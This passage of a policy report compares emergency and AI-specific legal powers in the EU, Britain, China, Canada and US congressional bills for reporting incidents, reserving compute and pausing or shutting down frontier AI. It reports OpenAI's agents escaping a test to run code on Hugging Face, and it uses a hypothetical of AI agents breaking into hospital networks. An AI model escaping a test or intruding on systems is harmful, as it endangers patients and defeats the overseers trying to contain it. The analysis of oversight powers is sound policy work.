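4. The Commission can then require companies in the chip supply chain to disclose their production capacity and any disruptions. The maximum fine for a false or late answer is €300,000.
5. As a last resort, it can make certain chip plants, and chip companies that accepted this condition with public money, put an order ahead of all others at a fair price. A company that refuses can owe up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day.

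A European rated order, unlike an American one, requires the Commission to hear the company first. The Commission must also drop the order if filling it would be an unreasonable economic burden. The larger difference is that the Chips Act covers the supply of chips and not their use, so the Commission could not order a cloud provider to rent out 20,000 chips already in its racks. It also could not get new chips quickly, because the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips, as the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) acknowledges.

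That document is a proposal to replace the 2023 law. It would let the Commission demand information before a crisis begins, including from foreign companies that sell in the EU, but only to assess the risk of a supply disruption. It would keep the crisis stage and the priority orders much as they are.

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 29, 2026, mainly aims to keep goods, services and workers moving across borders in a crisis. It was passed after member states closed their borders during the pandemic. The Council can activate the Act's emergency mode for up to six months at a time. The Commission can then ask companies to prioritize orders for "crisis-relevant goods", but this power doesn't cover semiconductors, which the Act leaves to the Chips Act, or computing time, which is a service.

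No EU law gives the Commission the power to reserve or redirect rented compute, but a member state might have that power. France's defense code lets the government requisition any goods and services needed to meet a threat to activities essential to the life of the nation. These could plausibly include chips in a French data center.

National governments can use old laws quickly, as the Netherlands did in 2025. On September 30 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. A few days later China restricted exports of the company's chips. The minister's order was meant to protect the supply of chips, but it helped cause a shortage because much of the company's packaging work was in China. European carmakers warned that they would have to stop production. The minister suspended the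 order on November 19. A government that seized a foreign developer's local chips could provoke similar retaliation.

### Britain's emergency regulations

Part 2 of the United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the King make emergency regulations on ministers' advice. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the country, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of health services, energy supplies and communications. If AI agents disabled a large hospital group, that would probably qualify as an emergency.

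The regulations must also be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate the emergency, and the need for them must be urgent. They are allowed only if existing law would be too slow or might not be effective enough, and each provision must be proportionate.

If the government meets those tests, its regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including requisitioning property and banning specified activities. They could require a report within 24 hours, requisition 20,000 chips in a British data center, and stop a training run there. The maximum prison term for disobeying them is only three months. Courts can strike down the regulations, including for breaching human rights.

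Parliament has more control over emergency powers than the US Congress does. Ministers must lay the regulations before it as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

No government has used Part 2. In March 2020 ministers said that COVID-19 had been known about for too long to count as an emergency under the Act, though some lawyers disagreed. They relied instead on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in six days. When Parliament can legislate that fast, ministers have little reason to make emergency regulations, which expire within a month and can be overturned by judges. AI agents moving through hospital networks might leave Parliament less than six days to act, which would make the case for emergency regulations stronger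 than it was in the pandemic.

### The British cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give Britain permanent powers over data centers. The House of Lords was due to consider the Commons' latest amendments on December 7, 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Regulated organizations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Data center operators would also have to warn customers the incident had probably harmed.

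The duties would apply to data centers with a computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, about 670 chips would reach the lower threshold and 6,700 the higher one. The duties would also cover operators based abroad if they provided data center services in Britain.

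Ministers could also order regulated organizations to take specific measures, such as closer monitoring or isolating a risky network, against cyber threats to national security, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records the government's statement that it would normally lay copies of these directions before Parliament, but might use other forms of scrutiny where national security prevented that. Once in force, this power could make the Civil Contingencies Act harder to use, because ministers would have to explain why a direction was not enough.

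A government amendment of October 19 added AI incidents to the bill, with detailed rules to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. A developer could be covered as a "critical supplier" just because an energy company uses its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause does too little. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but leaves reports of near-misses voluntary. When asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to reply in writing.

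Both criticisms could be right, since a power can apply rarely but be broad when it does. In the running example, the hospital break-in looks like the kind of event the clause describes. But until ministers write the secondary legislation, the developer cannot know what it would have to hand over, or how fast.

British ministers refused to add a power to switch AI off. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text of a proposal for "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or AI systems in them, in an AI emergency. Operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. They would have received as much notice as possible and could have challenged the decision in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government replied that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available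 elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed the BBC's reporting. This is a fair objection when the model runs abroad, but it does not address a dangerous model running in a British data center.

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for a separate AI safety law. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers are wary, and Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said in early December that if Britain forced rules on foreign developers, it could lose access to their models, as Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot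 pass a law to make AI risks go away* reported.

### China's emergency planning

China put AI into its national emergency planning in February 2025. The new National Emergency Response Plan lists "artificial intelligence security" next to earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that officials should monitor and prevent. Chinese emergency law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued nonbinding guidelines that apply the same phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

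China's binding deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. A company must report a fairly serious network incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, or one hour if it runs critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than any in the EU or the American states. The rules apply to companies that run networks in China or provide services over them, so the hospital's own report might arrive long before the developer's.

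Chinese governments can also requisition equipment and facilities in an emergency, with compensation and without a legislative vote. In practice, they may not need a formal emergency. Zhang and colleagues recount that after the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The regulators cited data security, and one official body warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails and production data.

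Zhang and colleagues argue that China's measures for reducing catastrophic risk during model development remain underdeveloped. They propose that regulators require every frontier developer to have a frontier safety policy, which names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits the company to specific protections if a model reaches them. Tests for those capabilities would be part of the prevention and monitoring phases. In the response phase, developers would cut off access to a dangerous model, and compute providers could suspend the hardware it was using.

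The proposal suits a system that already requires security assessments before public release. Its weakness is that developers would largely choose their own thresholds, and voluntary policies have a poor record. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and had not done so, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

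### Canada's Emergencies Act in court

Judges have tested the legal threshold for declaring an emergency more thoroughly in Canada than in Britain. The Emergencies Act, which replaced the War Measures Act in 1988, defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The situation must also either endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety beyond a province's capacity to cope, or seriously threaten the country's sovereignty or security.

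The Canadian government first used the Emergencies Act on February 14, 2022, after truckers protesting against COVID-19 rules occupied central Ottawa and blocked border crossings. It declared a "public order emergency", banned certain gatherings, and had banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. It could also direct towing companies to remove trucks in return for payment, a power similar to ordering a cloud provider to supply chips. The House of Commons approved the declaration by 185 votes to 151 on February 21, and the government ended it two days later.

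A public order emergency requires a "threat to the security of Canada", which the Act defines by reference to the intelligence service's statute. The relevant part of that definition covers serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court held that the cabinet had not had reasonable grounds to declare the emergency. He found that economic harm from blocked borders was not serious violence and that the police could have dealt with the protests under existing law. He also held that some measures violated the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in January 2026.

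However, Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry that the Act requires, had concluded in 2023 that the cabinet met the threshold, though he said that reasonable people could disagree. The court rulings still suggest that Canadian courts will hold a government to the wording of the statute even when it claims there is an emergency. But Mosley ruled 23 months after the declaration, long after the measures had ended.

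The AI agents would fit the public order category badly, because software that breaks into a hospital while pursuing an unrelated task has no political purpose. A "public welfare emergency" looks more promising, because it covers accidents, floods and epidemics that endanger life or property or interrupt essential services. The government would have to argue that an escape of AI agents is an accident, which seems reasonable if nobody intended it. It would also have to show that ordinary law was not enough, and it lost on that point in 2024.

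If it succeeded, the Canadian government could requisition property and regulate the distribution of essential goods, services and resources. "Services" would cover rented compute, so the Canadian text does not have the same problem as the European one. The Act also provides for reasonable compensation for losses, which a developer would probably not get if the American government ordered it to pause.

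### A developer beyond the border

| Power | Speed | Reach over a foreign developer | Rented compute? | Legislative control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reports in 2 to 15 days | Strong, if it offers the model in the EU | No | No vote on individual decisions |
| EU Chips Act crisis stage | Probably weeks | Weak | No | Ministers vote in the Council; the European Parliament is only informed |
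| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Same day | Weak outside Britain | Yes, in Britain | Both Houses must approve within seven days; 30-day limit |
| UK cyber bill | Reports in 24 hours, once in force | Covers foreign operators serving Britain; AI rules still to come | Only through security directions | Directions normally laid before Parliament |
| Chinese emergency and cyber rules | Reports in 1 to 4 hours | Can block the service | Yes, in China | Very little |
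| Canada's Emergencies Act | Same day | Weak outside Canada | Yes, in Canada | Either House can end the emergency |

The EU is in the strongest position to obtain the report, because the developer wants to keep selling in a large market and the possible fine is big enough to matter. Britain and Canada could order a report under emergency law, but they would struggle to punish a refusal if the developer had no staff or property there. They might learn more by asking the US government to share what it obtained under section 705, although that section's confidentiality rules could delay the answer.

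A local ban on the model would not protect the hospital either, because the agents can still reach a network in Leeds from a data center in Ohio. The British government would do better to make the hospital disconnect the affected systems and to have local cloud providers suspend any accounts the agents were using.

The other two demands depend on where the chips are. If a cloud provider had 20,000 suitable chips in Britain, emergency regulations could reserve them for network defense, regardless of who had rented them. The pause would be harder to achieve if most of the training chips were elsewhere. If the developer had 10,000 of its 100,000 training chips in Britain and the rest in the United States, and Britain shut its share down at the start, the run would continue on the other 90,000 and take about 129 days instead of 116.

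## Whether Congress should write a dedicated AI emergency power

An order to pause a frontier training run would usually have to come from the federal government, but no federal statute clearly authorizes one. In the summer of 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced three bills on the subject. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a model shut down. The AI Incident Reporting Act would only require reports. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

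### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an earlier proposal allowed 15 days, and that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of incident require no harm. Unlike in California, a theft of model weights would count even if nobody got hurt.

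The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". These assessors would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. If they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

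With or without a referral, the secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute in one of the ways the bill lists, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. "Imminent" means present or impending. The definition sets a high threshold for the size of the harm but a fairly loose one for its likelihood. In the running example, officials could probably meet it if the agents were inside a hospital group's network but would struggle if the agents had entered only a retail chain's.

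An order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip that step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close.
2. Within three days, the secretary sends the order to four committees of Congress.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order, but also picks the hearing officer.
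4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner, unless a final order replaces it.
5. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

A pause could therefore last 135 days before its first renewal, longer than the 116 days the developer's whole run would take. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

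No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If the secretary simply let the provisional order lapse, a judge might never decide whether the facts had justified it. At $3 per chip-hour, the idle time would cost the developer

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 45 days × $3 = $324 million.

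The secretary could not then issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which limits the damage to one such loss.

The bill would also take power away from the rest of the government. Federal officials, including the president, could use only its emergency section to limit a model's development because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A DPA directive that paused the run for that reason would be unenforceable. The rated order for 20,000 chips should remain valid because its purpose is to obtain defensive computing, but officials could not justify it by the danger of the new model. The restriction does not apply when officials cite a smaller danger, so they could avoid the bill's procedures by calling the risk serious but not catastrophic and using the DPA instead.

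States would also lose the power to impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. California's proposed shutdown power might survive, because shutdowns are not among the subjects the bill reserves.

### The kill switch and reporting bills

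Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if developing it took over $100 million worth of computing. The companies would have to keep the technical means to stop the system from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days.

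The homeland security secretary could order any of those steps once a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and any case where a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The literal wording of the second category could cover a coding agent that deletes the wrong folder, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

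The same definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped from it. The company would reply that the agents were still working on the test's tasks. Because the bill came so soon after that attack, it should settle whether the exclusion applies in such a case.

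The bill is also a weak basis for pausing a training run, because the actions it lists concern models in use. The list is not exhaustive, but a court applying the major questions doctrine might still find that the bill gives no power over training. DW adds that even a successful kill switch law would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. A developer also could not switch off a stolen copy of its model running on someone else's chips.

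Moran's other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would let Commerce choose which models to cover and give it 180 days to write the rules. Developers of those models would have to report incidents within seven days, or faster if serious harm was imminent or continuing. Moran said the bill would give the government the information it needs to act quickly, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That would depend on the faster deadline, which the bill leaves for Commerce to set.

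The bill covers dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. Developers would have to report evidence that a model could greatly accelerate AI research without prompting, if that could have serious security implications. They would also have to report near-misses, but only when luck, rather than their own safeguards, prevented harm. This would limit the number of reports, but officials would not learn how often safeguards had prevented harm.

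In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could regulate that company or take enforcement action against it based on the report. Officials could still use the report to contain a danger, and a victim could still sue using independent evidence. This protection would be broader than the promise Commerce could make under section 705, because it would also bind state attorneys general.

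LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, lists the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) as being with the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for emergency action | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | None; reports only |
| Decision-maker | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Commerce secretary sets and enforces the reporting rules |
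| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent or continuing |
| Duration of an order | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No limit | Not applicable |
| Review | Hearing within the department; district court in Washington, DC, after a final order | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days; D.C. Circuit | Hearing before a fine |
| Maximum civil fine | $1 million a day for reporting failures; $10 million a day for disobeying an order | $2 million a day; $20 million for disobeying an order | $2 million per violation, each day separate |
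| Status | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Introduced June 25, 2026; in committee |

### Prepare the old laws or write a new one

Some people would rather prepare to use the existing powers now, since an emergency may leave only days to act. Wasil and colleagues recommended drills and agreed triggers, which are preparations of this kind. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines for about four days, and Congress could not have debated a bill in that time. An official can draft a section 705 demand and a rated order today, leaving blanks for the date and the number of chips. Even if the FRONTIER Act passed tomorrow, the under secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. But preparation would not give the government the power to pause a training run, which it now lacks.

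Rozenshtein says Congress should set the rules for military AI. His reasoning extends to civilian orders, because the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial production, doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before the government may stop it. The R Street Institute's *President Biden’s Defense Production Act power grab* goes further, arguing that Congress should authorize such powers separately for each emergency. It notes that President Trump could have asked for his ventilator powers in the pandemic relief bills. That was feasible in 2020, when the main relief law came two weeks after the emergency declaration, but two weeks would be a long time to wait if AI agents were spreading through hospital networks.

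The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* objected to Executive Order 14110 partly because the dangers seemed remote. It noted that a prize for a model that could match a Math Olympiad gold medalist was still unclaimed. Models reached that level in July 2025, so this argument is now weaker. The paper also objected that unelected officials were setting the standards under a wartime law. That objection still applies, and it is a reason for Congress to write the standards itself.

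A third group distrusts emergency laws in general. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the DPA has become a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy, and that both parties have used it to subsidize favored industries. Mercatus writers made a related complaint when Biden used the act to regulate AI. On this view, a president would eventually use an AI emergency power for purposes other than controlling dangerous AI.

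### Whether emergency powers spread

The length of American emergencies supports the third group. The one over Iran has lasted since 1979, and the energy emergency declared in January 2025 still let the president bypass a safeguard on spending 15 months later. In April 2026, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) relied on that emergency to support spending on petroleum. It was one of five such determinations that President Trump issued that day. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026), they used the emergency declaration to waive the DPA's spending conditions.

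In October the administration turned to fuel prices. Vice President Vance announced at a Texas rally on October 13 that the administration would use the DPA to help expand a local refinery. Nine days later President Trump said he would spend $150 million under the act to increase gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). At the time, gasoline cost $4.29 a gallon and diesel $6.32, and the midterm elections were less than two weeks away. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that DPA money was also going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

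The energy secretary promised lower costs for families and businesses, but experts doubted it. Andy Lipow, an oil consultant quoted in Financial Express' *'Millions of gallons of fuel'* (2026), said that working refineries were already making all the diesel they could. More money would take months or years to help.

Still, fuel is related to the DPA, because the act's definition of national defense includes energy production. Vance also said the refinery would make fuel to military specifications. The war with Iran had cut energy shipments, and Congress had provided $1 billion in DPA money for energy projects in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, Joel Dodge traces the act's history as a tool against rising prices and wants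 to strengthen it for that purpose. In June President Trump had also used the act for munitions, a use very close to its original purpose.

Congress has also taken emergency powers back, including the DPA's original powers to fix prices and seize property. The U.S. Army Heritage and Education Center's *Defense Production Act 1950-2020* concludes that amendments have limited the president's ability to manage the economy. So the act gives presidents fewer powers than it did in 1950, but the critics are right that presidents can use the remaining ones for many more purposes. Congress wrote most of the broad language that allows this.

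The refinery money is also an imperfect warning about AI, because a subsidy does not force anyone to do anything. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a closer parallel. A government that wanted to punish a developer could declare that the developer's next model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and under the FRONTIER Act it might have 45 days before a court examined the evidence. Present law carries a similar risk of abuse, since officials threatened Anthropic with the DPA. A specific definition of catastrophic risk would at least give a judge a standard for testing the government's claim.

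### What safeguards cost in speed

Automatic expiry doesn't delay the initial order, when speed matters most. But staff must later justify the order again, when they may still be handling the incident. The Kill Switch Act has no expiry, so a company would have to ask the secretary or a court to end an order that was no longer needed. The FRONTIER Act's time limits are better, but presidents routinely renew national emergencies, which shows that a deadline can do little to end emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act should make renewal harder because it requires a new finding on current facts, which the developer can challenge in court.

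None of the bills requires Congress to approve an order. Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber to end an emergency over the president's objection. It could instead make an AI order take effect immediately but lapse after, say, 30 days unless both chambers approved it. A necessary pause could then lapse because Congress was in recess or fighting over something else. Requiring approval only for renewals would reduce that risk and still prevent a secretary from single-handedly stopping a company's work for a year.

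A narrow definition of the danger slows officials down because they must gather evidence before acting. On the first day of an intrusion, they may not know whether the damage could reach $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act sensibly accepts a preliminary determination first and requires the full finding later. The Kill Switch Act's broad definition would allow a faster order, but it would also cover a good deal of ordinary software misbehavior.

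Court review is the hardest to balance. If a judge wrongly suspends an order, a dangerous run resumes. But that risk doesn't seem to require 45 days without ordinary review. Congress could bar courts from suspending a provisional order for seven days and let a judge examine the evidence during that week, in secret if necessary. At $3 per chip-hour, seven idle days would cost the developer about $50 million, compared with $324 million for 45 days.

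Officials can write their reasons for an order in hours rather than weeks, and they need those reasons anyway to defend it. Publishing them can take longer, because staff must first remove details of unrepaired flaws. The FRONTIER Act requires only final orders, renewals and rescissions to be published, so the public might never hear of a pause that ended within 45 days. A one-line notice naming the company and the type of danger, published on the day of the order, would take minutes and give attackers very little useful information.
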